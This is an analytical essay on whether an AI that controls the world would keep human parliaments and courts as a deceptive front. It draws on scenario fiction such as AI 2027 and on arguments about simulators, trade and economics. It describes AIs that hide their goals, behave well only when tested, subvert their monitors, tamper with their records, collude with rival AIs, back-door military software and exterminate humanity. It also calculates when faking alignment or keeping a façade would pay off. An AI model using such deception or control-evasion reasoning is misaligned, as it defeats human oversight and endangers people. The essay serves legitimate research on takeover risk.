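Prestige differs from the other benefits on Hyde's list because a ruler can't get it by seizing territory. The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that people and states want recognition about as much as they want safety. By recognition he means that others accept that you have a legitimate standing and that they may not treat you however they like. A teacher, for example, needs students who treat him as one. Wendt asks, "Who, in short, recognizes the world state?" because states have always had other states to recognize them.

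Wendt gives two answers. The state and its members can recognize each other, as already happens inside countries. The state can also define itself against its past of separate states and wars, much as today's Germany defines itself partly against the Nazi state. Wendt concedes that the past can't literally recognize anybody and calls this only a "functional equivalent." Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for extraterrestrials.

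If an AI singleton wanted recognition, human opinion would matter more to it than to an ordinary dictator, who can look for admirers abroad. But it would have no use for a façade. Wendt follows the philosopher Hegel, who argued that a master gets no satisfaction from a slave's respect, because he has forced it from someone whose opinion he thinks worthless. Respect won by deception would presumably be no better. An AI that wanted real recognition would have to take people seriously and let them give it freely.

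It might not have to hold elections, though. Wendt notes that people have accepted monarchies and communist states as legitimate, and he thinks prosperity, efficiency and enforced equality might count for more than democracy in a world state.

But Wendt gives no reason to think an AI would want recognition. He derives a state's wish for recognition from the wishes of its human members, who can't be secure in their own standing if others despise their group. This would hold for a democratic world republic, but an AI that rules people is not made up of them, so it does not inherit their wishes. It might have picked up a desire for approval in training, or its makers might have given it one, but either would be a fact about that particular AI and not a consequence of ruling the world.

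The other part of Wendt's argument is about stability and does not depend on what the ruler wants. If a conqueror took over the world and refused to recognize the people he had conquered, Wendt expects they would eventually try to break away. He admits that unequal governments have lasted for long periods because people put their safety first or came to believe they deserved no better. His larger claim, that a world state is inevitable, is much more doubtful. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will. But resentment among the conquered could be a problem for a world ruler even if a world state is not inevitable.

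A singleton can by definition defeat such revolts, and Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control might let one last forever. If Wendt is right about people, an AI that ruled without their acceptance would have to keep suppressing them or changing what they wanted. This was hard for human empires, partly because their soldiers and police were people who wanted recognition too.

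## Could a world-controlling AI still have an outside audience?

An AI would have to deal with outsiders until it became a singleton, and even afterwards it might suspect that someone beyond its reach was judging it. Its possible audiences include governments and AIs it has not yet defeated, rivals that survive by treaty, beings who might be running our world as a simulation, and civilizations too distant to contact.

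Any of these might give an AI a reason to treat people well, but not all of them would give it a reason to put up a front, because a front works only on an audience that can't see what is behind it. Election observers, for example, can watch a polling station but not a ruler's planning meetings, so rulers learned to cheat away from the polling station.

### Before the AI has won

The contest period is the time before a rising AI has beaten or absorbed every rival. During this time, the foreign motive for a façade fully applies. Governments could cut power to the AI's data centers, bomb them or back a different AI, and they would not know for certain what the AI wanted. Like Hyde's cheating ruler, the AI would gain a lot if outsiders believed it was honest.

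Nobody has observed such a contest, so the most detailed accounts are fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they admit that they are guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than they are.

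In the story AI 2027, a model called Agent-4 wants to keep growing and doing research, has no concern for what people want, and hides this from its developer, OpenBrain. OpenBrain's tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well. The US government keeps its allies quiet by giving them limited access to an older model, until a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain has a much stronger one that may be working against the company. The government sets up an oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the darker of the two endings.

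Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly stage an open coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through existing institutions instead. It gives officials excellent advice and trades favors among them. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. Older models nominally monitor it, but it has completely subverted the monitoring. American oversight has become a façade, although most people involved believe it is real.

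In 2029 the United States and China announce a peace deal in which each country will replace its AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be the flourishing of both countries. International monitors watch as the Americans replace the chips that run Agent-5. The replacement is real, but the two old AIs have designed Consensus-1 as a compromise between their own goals. The monitors are like election observers who correctly certify an honest count when the election doesn't decide who governs.

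Consensus-1 has no rival, yet the pretense in *AI 2027* continues until mid-2030. Political leaders still act as if they lead. Consensus-1 asks for permission to expand into areas where people live, and they grant it. Then it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It waits this long because it cares a great deal about succeeding, and more power improves its chances. With no foreign power left, the only audience for this last part of the pretense is the people Consensus-1 rules.

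The story also contains a façade with no audience. By 2035, Agent-4's version of utopia includes bioengineered, human-like creatures that sit in offices, look at reports and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) varies the story by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors. In this version the United States shuts Agent-4 down, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allied with the leading Chinese AI, Deep-2. It leaks itself onto the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the Americans shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It promises that if they run it on their own computers, they will be able to see everything it does and switch it off whenever they like.

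More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, Brazil and India, start using the AI. They serve as its black knights, foreign backers that shield a regime from outside pressure, as Russia did for Lukashenka. They only appear to control the AI. It secretly helps criminal gangs so that the police will need its help, and it plants back doors in military software.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 then estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, so they bargain. They offer to let Elara-3, an American AI that actually serves its makers, do as it likes on Earth and have a quarter of the rest of the universe, while they keep the other three-quarters. The public hears only about an arms-control treaty, which a new AI, also called Consensus-1, will enforce. The highest levels of the US government know that it will also enforce the division of space. The governments that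 trusted Agent-4 and Deep-2 find this out decades later, when Elara-3 helps the United States overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes and set up a world government.

These scenarios are not evidence of what an AI would do, and they are not independent of each other. The main writer of the second took the idea of Consensus-1 from the first, and Kokotajlo worked on both. He thinks the second moves a bit too fast and is a bit too optimistic. But they show how the foreign motive could work. In both, an AI that people could still stop has good reason to leave governments in place and let them believe they are in charge.

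### Rivals that survive by treaty

If the contest ends in a treaty, the surviving AIs become one another's foreign audience. None of them would then be a singleton, though an enforcer like Consensus-1 might be. Most of them would seem to have little reason to care whether parliaments still met. Agent-4 and Deep-2, for example, care little about Earth. They need assurance that the other parties will keep to the deal, and they get it by jointly designing the AI that enforces it.

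Rival AIs are also a hard audience to fool. In *AI 2027*, only Agent-5's Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is up to, and it recognizes that it would do the same in Agent-5's place. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to spend a week examining each other's memories and behavior. Agent-4 has tampered with its records beforehand, yet Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile. The human scientists judging the results from outside find them ambiguous.

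A rival might care about people for its own reasons, as Elara-3 does, and make treating them well a condition of the treaty. But it would presumably insist on inspecting how they were treated, and it would do so better than any human observer mission.

Under such a treaty, an AI might fool one kind of outsider, people living under another AI who are considering moving. Thompson (2025) applies the economics of competition between governments to superintelligent AIs that want to acquire wealth. If people can flee from one AI to another, competition restrains each AI, because one that takes everything from its subjects will lose them. This gives an AI a reason to actually treat people well, but people choosing where to move would have to judge a distant AI partly by its reputation, and an AI could advertise elections that decided nothing. Those people would be a foreign audience in the same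 sense as Togo's donors.

This would work best if people could enter the AI's territory but not leave it, since those who left could warn others. It also depends on human work being worth competing for. In *AI 2027*, only a few niche industries can still sell anything to the robot economy by late 2029. Thompson argues that even an AI with no competitors would have an interest in what people produced, but people it had trapped would not be a foreign audience.

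### Simulators

An AI that had beaten every rival might still wonder whether its victory was real. Its whole world could be a computer simulation that a more advanced civilization was running to see what it would do. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that this doubt could save humanity. He credits the basic idea to a message-board post from 2007 and notes that Bostrom later discussed it too. His version goes like this:

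1. Some human civilization builds a superintelligence that does what its makers want, and spreads through space.
2. It spends a small part of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over the world.
3. Some of the simulated AIs take over. If one stops other dangerous AIs from appearing and then rewrites its own code so that it will never harm people, the simulators give it ten real planets.
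4. If it harms people instead, or starts testing whether its world is real before it has rewritten itself, the simulators stop it. The best it can then expect is a server to run on.
5. An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it spares Earth.

The bargain can be attractive even to an AI that doubts it is in a simulation. Suppose it only wants planets that it can turn into paperclips, and it puts the chance of being in a simulation of this kind at *p*. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is in one and loses one planet if it isn't. It should therefore spare them if 10*p* is more than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent.

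The AI could instead keep up a façade, leaving people and their parliaments alone for now while planning to dispose of them later. But in Matolcsi's plan, the simulators have superintelligent help in checking whether the AI has made sure that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people. If they catch a fraction *r* of the fakes, an AI that fakes loses 10*pr* planets on average and keeps 1 − *p* that it would otherwise have given up. An AI that thinks it has an even chance of being in a simulation should therefore fake only if the simulators would miss more than nine fakes out of ten, and one that puts the chance at 20 percent only if they would miss more than six out of ten.

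A good objection is that simulators might have access to an AI's mind without understanding it. OpenBrain can examine every part of Agent-4, and its probes pick up signs that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover, but it can't tell whether these are false alarms. The simulators in Matolcsi's argument are unlikely to have this trouble, because they come from a civilization that built a superintelligence with the goals it intended, which would have required learning a great deal about how to tell what an AI really wants.

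The simulators would not ask for elections anyway. Matolcsi wants the AI to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years and to intervene only to stop them from destroying themselves. Human governments would decide most things but could not, for example, build a rival AI. This arrangement resembles Bostrom's undetectable machine, and the governments would not be a façade kept for an audience.

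Many commenters on Matolcsi's post doubted that the bargain would work. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, questioned whether anybody today can commit a future civilization to paying. Dai compared such a commitment to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Another reply was that the AI would also not know whether the future civilization would pay, so it might put the chance at one half and still accept.

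Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that won could also run simulations, in which young AIs that ignored people's interests got away with it. If AIs win far more often than people do, they will have far more resources for this. Bushnaq thinks the simulations would cancel out and leave an ordinary negotiation, in which humanity's share roughly equals its chance of winning. That share might be enough for Earth to survive for a year or for a billion years. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought that one hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed. Matolcsi added that some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, so an AI would find it hard to offer more than they would.

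Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued before Matolcsi's post that clever simulation arguments would not save humanity. In his replies, he said the outcome depends on whether the civilizations that succeed have enough resources to bargain for the ones that fail, not on the number of simulations. He made a rough calculation using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which different outcomes happen in different branches of reality. If humanity's success would take 75 lucky quantum coin flips, the surviving branches have only about 1/2^75 of the weight of the doomed ones, and everything they own could be traded for barely one star. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that, especially if the count includes branches that split from ours 200 years ago.

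Sparing the Earth may also mean giving up much more than a planet. An AI that wanted to expand as fast as possible might use up the whole Earth as its first factory, so sparing it could cause a delay. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach forever. That is far more than ten planets, but only about one five-billionth of the reachable universe, so Matolcsi thinks a successful civilization could still offer more than the AI would lose through the delay.

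Other simulators might want something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a speculative case in which an AI helps with a takeover because it expects future AIs to reward it. An AI trying to please that audience would have a reason to treat people badly. Matolcsi accepts that there may be too many possible simulators for an AI to guess what they want, though he thinks this unlikely. He also warns that an AI in a hurry to take over might kill a great many people even if it accepted his argument.

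A mistaken AI is probably the most likely to put on a show for simulators. Developers train AIs partly by grading what they do, and a grader may not see why they do it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Anyone who checked only its score would have thought it had learned the task.

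An AI trained for years by such graders might treat simulators as one more grader. Matolcsi expects the AI to work out what simulators want much as it learned to predict what would earn a high reward in training. The AI might then keep parliaments open to look good to them. But it would have to overlook that simulators are running its mind, while graders see only its answers, and an AI capable of taking over the world seems unlikely to miss that.

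### Distant civilizations

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises the possibility that an AI would keep people alive because aliens it met later would compensate it. Even an AI that controlled the world could expect to meet aliens in the distant future, and they might see only the humans it chose to show them.

That still gives it little reason to keep human institutions going in the meantime. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilization is probably at least 100 million light-years away. An AI could store brain scans, as Consensus-1 does after killing everyone, and set up a convincing human society shortly before the visitors arrived. Soares suspects that aliens would be more likely to buy copies of human minds than to pay for a living Earth.

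Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers civilizations that an AI might never meet. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences matter most at the largest scale. These could be simulators, advanced civilizations elsewhere in a vast or infinite universe, or even a god. The paper is a draft, and he is unsure whether anyone else exists in the observable universe.

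Acausal trade, as philosophers and AI researchers call it, could let a civilization influence an AI it can't reach. Suppose the AI wants there to be more paperclips anywhere in the universe, not just nearby. A distant civilization could make some on its own planets, but only if it concluded, from studying how such AIs come about and how they reason, that they spare the people who built them. The AI could work this out too, and would then have a reason to spare people, even though neither side had ever sent the other a message.

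A trade with a distant civilization works only if the AI cares about places it will never see, because the civilization can offer only changes to those places. The civilization also has to guess what the AI wants. Soares notes that for every AI that wants paperclips, there may be another that wants giant gold obelisks.

A façade would be useless in this trade. The distant civilization can't see Earth's parliaments, so keeping them open sends it no signal. It can only estimate what an AI of this kind would do, and a good estimate would include any plan to close the parliaments later.

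A less careful civilization might predict only that such AIs leave parliaments standing, and might reward them for that. But it would do so only if it cared whether parliaments existed and not whether they decided anything. China came close to that attitude toward Myanmar's election, but partly because it had to deal with the government there. A civilization that can never deal with Earth would not have that reason.

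Bostrom also suggests that the host might judge how an AI makes decisions as well as what it decides, and that a hard maximizing attitude might itself be wrong. An AI that spared people only for the reward might then fare worse than one that spared them out of respect.

Bostrom also doesn't assume that the host would side with humanity. It might care about the welfare of people here, but its norms might give human interests less weight than we would like, and he thinks it could be unwise to insist that our norms prevail. A superintelligence that followed the host's norms might keep human institutions, change them or abolish them, depending on what it believed the host wanted. In the extreme case he imagines, the superintelligence would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

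## What reasons to keep human institutions as a front would remain?

The only audience left for a world-controlling AI to fool would be the people it ruled. Like Augustus and the Tokugawa shoguns, it might want their cooperation, and people might stay calm and keep working more readily under offices they already obeyed. It might also keep the old institutions because replacing them would take a lot of resources, or simply because it liked having them.

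A front also costs something. A simple rule, which is this report's own illustration and comes from no source, is to keep the front while its upkeep costs less than the resistance it prevents plus the human work it secures:

U < p × D + L

U is the yearly burden of keeping up the front. It includes salaries and buildings, but a ruler who wants a parliament to look real must also wait for its votes and accept some laws he dislikes. The front lowers the yearly chance of serious resistance by p, and D is the damage such resistance would do. L is the value of the work people do only because the front exists.

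In the invented numbers below, "early" means the AI still depends on people, and "late" means it has its own factories, robots and police.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep (U) | 2 | 2 |
| Cut in the chance of resistance (p) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Damage from resistance (D) | 50 | 5 |
| Resistance prevented (p × D) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Work secured (L) | 3 | 0 |
| Total benefit | 8 | 0.5 |
| Decision | Keep | Drop |

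Early on, either benefit alone would justify the upkeep. Later, both together would not, though a front with upkeep below 0.5 would still be worth having. The rule also assumes that the AI wants people around. An AI that planned to kill everyone, like the one in *AI 2027*, would need a front only until it was ready to do so.

### Avoiding resistance

A human controller with a loyal AI might make the same calculation. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a CEO of OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, whose AIs secretly serve him alone. The story assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that one company is far ahead, and that its CEO is hungry for power. The team's guesses at the chance of a CEO becoming dictator, if the AIs themselves don't take over, range from 2 to 20 percent.

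In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the CEO could probably seize power openly after the 2028 election, either with the military's autonomous weapons or by steering public opinion. He keeps the president in place instead. A footnote gives the reason that even with a superintelligence, a military coup might bring a lot of needless turmoil and pushback. He replaces the president's advisers with his own people and becomes like a shogun, while the president, like an emperor, has legal authority but no real power. When the United States and China divide Earth and space between them, Chinese diplomats negotiate with the CEO first. Xi Jinping and the American president then hold a ceremonial meeting and shake hands on what the CEO wanted. China's leaders already know that the CEO makes the decisions, so the ceremony can only be for other people.

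The AI lets the American public find out about the CEO's power slowly, to keep the outcry small. The president botches a crisis and the CEO steps in. Congress passes a disastrous law, then retreats when the CEO urges it to. His dominance "becomes a joke, then a meme, then a fait accompli." The story leaves open whether Congress and the president keep their "fig leaf" far into the future, as beloved and powerless as the British king, or the CEO tires of the charade and takes formal control too. By that point a front would bring him little benefit or trouble, so the choice could depend on his mood.

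The CEO shares the world with China, so he is not a singleton. A singleton would have even less reason to fear its subjects. By Bostrom's definition, it cannot lose power to a revolution, so D includes only the losses from a failed rebellion, such as wrecked machines and extra policing. A stricter reading of the definition makes D smaller. If the ruler could stop every rebellion before it did any harm, D would be zero and the front would prevent nothing. The definition therefore rules out a foreign audience and also removes most of the reason to deceive the domestic one.

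There is one exception, because Bostrom requires the ability to prevent threats but doesn't specify the means, and a front could be one of them. An AI might be safe from uprisings only because people believed their parliament governed. It would then have a strong reason to keep the parliament, since D would include everything it had. But its safety would depend on a secret, so it would have an equally strong reason to find sturdier protection, such as surveillance or mind control. Once it had that, it would no longer need the front for safety.

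A singleton's power would also make a front less dangerous to keep. If no rebellion could hurt the singleton, it would not have to worry about subjects turning the front against it, as Japan's rebels did in 1868. Part of U would therefore disappear along with most of D.

An AI that ruled openly would have to justify its rule, which might be harder for it than for a king or a president. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) traces the legitimacy of AI to confidence in its design, its apparent neutrality and its efficiency, and calls these foundations "brittle." One conspicuous failure could damage all of them at once. Voters with an elected government would have somebody else to blame, and might feel they had dealt with the problem once they had removed a minister. This is a guess about how people would react, but human rulers have often sacrificed ministers to deflect blame. Deflecting blame would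 give the AI a reason to keep elections that actually change who holds office, as long as the office has no power that matters to the AI.

### Officials who already obey

A new ruler can often get more done through an existing office than through a new one, because people are used to obeying it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how an AI could come to govern through existing offices without any change in the law. It separates the right to decide from the practical capacity to govern. China's emperors had the right to decide, but they could not read every report, so they depended on the people who sorted the reports and drafted the replies. Under the Tang dynasty, emperors began using palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and their office eventually became more powerful than the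 chancellor's.

An AI that summarizes documents and drafts decisions is in a similar position. An official who can approve a polished draft in a minute has little reason to spend a day reconstructing the evidence behind it, so the official still signs while the AI does most of the deciding. Niu tests one implication of this with data on many countries from 2016 to 2024. Governments with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu thinks they may be absorbing failures before anybody outside notices. They may also have fewer failures, and the test, which Niu presents as a check on plausibility, can't show which explanation is right.

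The Qin chancellor Zhao Gao, another of Niu's examples, had most of the power and still needed the front. In 207 BC he wanted to revolt but doubted that the court would follow him, so he tested the officials by presenting the emperor with a deer and calling it a horse. Some agreed, some kept quiet, and he later prosecuted the ones who had called it a deer. Yet according to one passage in Sima Qian's history, after he drove the emperor to suicide and put on the imperial seal, none of the officials would follow him. He gave the seal to a member of the royal family, who had him killed.

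Zhao Gao needed the officials, and for a while an AI might need human officials too. The law alone can create such a need. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AIs can run companies and need human managers only because the rules bar AIs from operating in certain settings. A person's signature is then valuable even if the person contributes nothing else. It would stay valuable only as long as somebody could enforce the rules against the AI, and nobody could enforce them against a singleton.

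### Would people's work stay useful?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligence would soon have no use for people. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. A person and an AI playing chess together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does by itself. If a superintelligence wanted varied advice, it could design minds that are more diverse than humanity and take fewer resources to run.

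In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to horses, whose numbers fell by more than 80 percent from a peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were still useful, and others belonged to people who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would survive a superintelligence only for one of these reasons, and they expect neither to hold.

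*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* doubts that the weak can go on ruling the strong even in name. It imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which they make by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody could predict when the people would revolt, but one can safely predict that they would end up with nearly all the power. The argument is convincing about who would hold power, but less so about whether the old forms would disappear. The Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan's powerless emperors, and the people of the city might likewise hold the mouse vote once a year as a ceremony, provided that the result no longer bound anybody.

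AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* suggests that even very unequal parties could gain from trade. It estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, probably less than people charge to sweep it. The obstacle to hiring ants is that we can't explain the job or the payment to them. A superintelligence could explain both to us, so it might hire us for work we do cheaply.

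But a cafeteria owner who could talk to ants would still compare their work with a cleaning robot's. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes this point with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. Even if he would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from an Oreo cookie, nobody can charge him $77 for it when he can buy one for less elsewhere. People's work would similarly be worth no more to an AI than the resources needed to replace it, and an AI can build replacements.

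Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the best argument on the other side. It concerns an AI with no rivals, whose subjects cannot flee, and which cares only about acquiring something people produce, such as zinc. In each period the AI can steal everything, which gives it S, or tax people moderately, which gives it the smaller amount T. After a theft, people have no reason to produce much, so from then on it gets only s. The AI's patience is δ, the present value of one unit that arrives a period from now. Taxing is better than stealing if

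δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose that stealing brings in 10 in the first period and 1 in every later period, while taxing brings in 4 in every period. The AI should then tax if its discount factor δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than that, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

Such an AI might limit its own power, as some kings did to encourage their subjects to invest. Thompson mentions a fixed tax schedule, due process before the AI takes anything, and a cap on its share. If people produced 10 units and the AI took 40 percent, it would get 4. If a 30 percent cap encouraged them to produce 15, it would get 4.5.

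If this is right, a world-controlling AI would have a selfish reason to keep courts, and perhaps a body that checked its tax demands. But a mere front would serve this purpose poorly. People would invest because they expected the AI to respect the cap on taxes, and they would stop when they found out that it didn't. Nobody could force the AI to respect the cap, so investors could judge it only by its record. The AI would do best by keeping its promises, and the courts would then have some real say.

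Thompson's result also depends on the AI having no good replacement for the people it robs. If it could take everything once and then have machines produce M in every later period, with M at least as large as T, it would gain more than by taxing people, no matter how patient it was. Thompson replies that a superintelligence might be better than people at everything and still leave zinc mining to them, because its computing power had more valuable uses. That argument holds while computing power is scarce, but it fails once the AI can use the land and energy that support a miner to run a machine that mines more, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They are probably right about an AI that can build whatever it likes. Until then, L could stay well above zero, and an AI that needed human work might need it for years.

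### Replacing a system that works

Some human autocrats hold real elections because they are too weak to end them, which could not be true of a singleton. But even a strong ruler may keep an awkward system to avoid the expense of replacing it. In the late example, the front costs 2 a year and brings in 0.5, a net loss of 1.5. If replacing it cost 10 once, the replacement would pay for itself in just under seven years. A general who expected to hold power for five years would therefore keep the front, while an AI that expected to rule for millennia would replace it unless the replacement were enormously expensive.

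Patience can therefore lead the AI to treat people better while making it more willing to abolish their institutions. The AI in Thompson's model spares people because it cares about future income, and for the same reason it would accept a one-time expense to get rid of a wasteful parliament.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) warns against assuming that AI will sweep existing arrangements aside. Early choices can bind an industry for a long time because of money already spent, routines, and the difficulty of getting everybody to change at once. Britain's Parliament settled a fight between railway companies over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, which had more than twenty widths, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make the same width standard.

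The American railroads also show how such a lock-in can end. In 1886 companies across the South agreed on a date and moved the rails on about 11,500 miles of track in roughly two days. Reaching that agreement had been the hard part. Bostrom thinks every possible singleton would share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems, so a singleton should find this kind of obstacle the easiest to overcome.

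An AI might also need nothing that resembled the old system. The abstract of a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, points out that the value of governing people by law depends on what people are like. They can process only so much information, play favorites, and have trouble coordinating in large numbers. Rules help them work around these limits, and an agent without those limits has less reason to value the rule of law. But an AI's subjects would still have them. If it wanted eight billion people to go about their lives without constant supervision, it would need rules they could remember and somebody to settle their quarrels. Existing legislatures and courts already provide both.

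### A ruler that nobody notices

An AI that left this work to people could be the "virtually undetectable" singleton that Bostrom describes. He warns against assuming that a singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to micromanage and expand its powers. A ruler that can stop anything it dislikes doesn't need to supervise everything else.

How much the old institutions would hinder such a ruler depends on what it wants. If it cared only about stopping anybody from building a rival, it could ignore nearly all of parliament's laws. U might then fall to 0.2, and even the small late benefit of 0.5 would justify keeping the parliament. If it wanted the land, metals and sunlight that people use, almost every decision they made would get in its way. The idea of a singleton leaves open what the ruler wants, so it implies neither Bostrom's quiet machine nor the resource-seeking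 one that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

If people knew about the AI and what it forbade, their parliaments would resemble Scotland's, which runs schools and hospitals but has no say over the army. Few people would call that a façade. If they didn't know, the parliaments would be a façade, because people would be wrong about who had the last word. The AI might stay hidden because people who learned that a machine ruled them might protest, but an AI that could easily handle protests would gain little from secrecy.

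*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a transparent arrangement in which a superintelligent system has a defined role in government and human institutions keep full authority over everything they have not delegated to it. The constitution lets those institutions constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role. The paper identifies problems with this arrangement even if the AI's goals are good.

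Whether human institutions are a front depends on what the AI would do if people tried to suspend it. If it would comply, the institutions have the final say and the AI alone is not a singleton. The AI and the institutions together could still be one, because Bostrom allows elected representatives to decide a singleton's goals. If it would refuse, the suspension clause is a façade. The two cases could look the same for centuries if people were content and never used the clause.

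### Fronts that nobody planned

Institutions can also lose their power without any ruler deciding to keep them as a front. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects AI to be much better at pursuing easily measured goals than people's actual goals. In this scenario, police forces will reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures. Laws will look as if they address real problems. Investors will own shares in increasingly profitable companies, and when they try to use their wealth to change the world, their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because the appearance of prosperity is also easy to measure.

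Christiano also thinks that training might produce AIs that seek influence. They would behave well while society could still recover from a large failure of its automated systems, because being useful would be the best way to gain influence. Once society could no longer recover, they would have less reason to play along with existing institutions, and military leaders might find that their orders had no effect. This is the change from early to late in the table, though no single ruler has to decide anything.

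Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call a similar process "gradual disempowerment." AIs replace people as workers, makers of culture and eventually state staff, until institutions no longer depend on people and slowly stop serving them. This can happen without anyone conspiring, and the institutions remain because nobody has abolished them, even if no audience demands them.

Jedlička doubts that people would let this happen quietly, and criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for giving conflict only a small role. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects people whose living depends on the AI industry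 to defend it, so the conflict could be between two groups of humans.

These examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will win. The British government put down the Luddites with soldiers and hangings, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. An AI that had not yet won control would still have to take even a losing revolt seriously, because a rival could exploit it. Unlike Hun Sen's elections, institutions hollowed out by neglect have no ruler guarding them, so an angry public might be able to vote some of its power back. If a singleton formed before that happened, it would inherit a ready-made front and could decide whether to maintain it.

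### Keeping them for their own sake

A ruler may value institutions apart from their usefulness to him. In the rule, this is an extra benefit, V, on the right-hand side. In the late example, V would have to be more than 1.5 for the front to survive, which could be trivial to an AI that owned a solar system. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* calculates that a superintelligence capturing all the Sun's output would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and the essay argues that he would still refuse to give that to a stranger who asked. However small the sacrifice, an AI would keep the front for this reason only if it valued the institutions.

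A human controller could easily have a reason to keep human institutions as a front. The CEO in the AI Futures Project's scenario may have been sincere about leading humanity into a glorious future, and he might enjoy being the power behind a president more than being president. He might also be sentimental about Congress, or not want to think of himself as a dictator.

An AI that valued people's consent would have a reason to keep human institutions, but it would have to tell people the truth and let at least some of their decisions bind it. A front would therefore be no use to it, just as it would be no use to an AI that wanted the recognition Wendt describes. An AI that valued the forms of those institutions for their own sake would be satisfied with a parliament that decided nothing.

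An AI trained on human writing might conceivably pick up either preference. Yudkowsky and Soares think this unlikely in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They suspect that absorbing values from our surroundings is a human quirk. Even if an AI did come to like people, its other preferences would distort that liking. People who love nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked humanity would probably want to change us too. The office creatures in *AI 2027*, which approve of everything, show how far such changes could go.

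Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AIs that care about people a little but in the wrong way. One governs forever by the values of the 2020s, however much people outgrow them. Another lets humanity change but influences the direction of that change. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that things will get even that far, so they offer these as examples, not predictions, to argue that caring about people in the right way is a very small target.

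Many more possible values would lead an AI to keep a façade of self-government than to keep real self-government. An AI that wanted to preserve the world of the 2020s would presumably hold elections, because people held them then, and overrule any result that would change that world. One that wanted to steer human decisions would let parliaments debate but nudge them toward the answers it liked. An AI that ends up caring about people in a slightly wrong way may well keep the institutions and take away their power, without wanting to deceive anyone.
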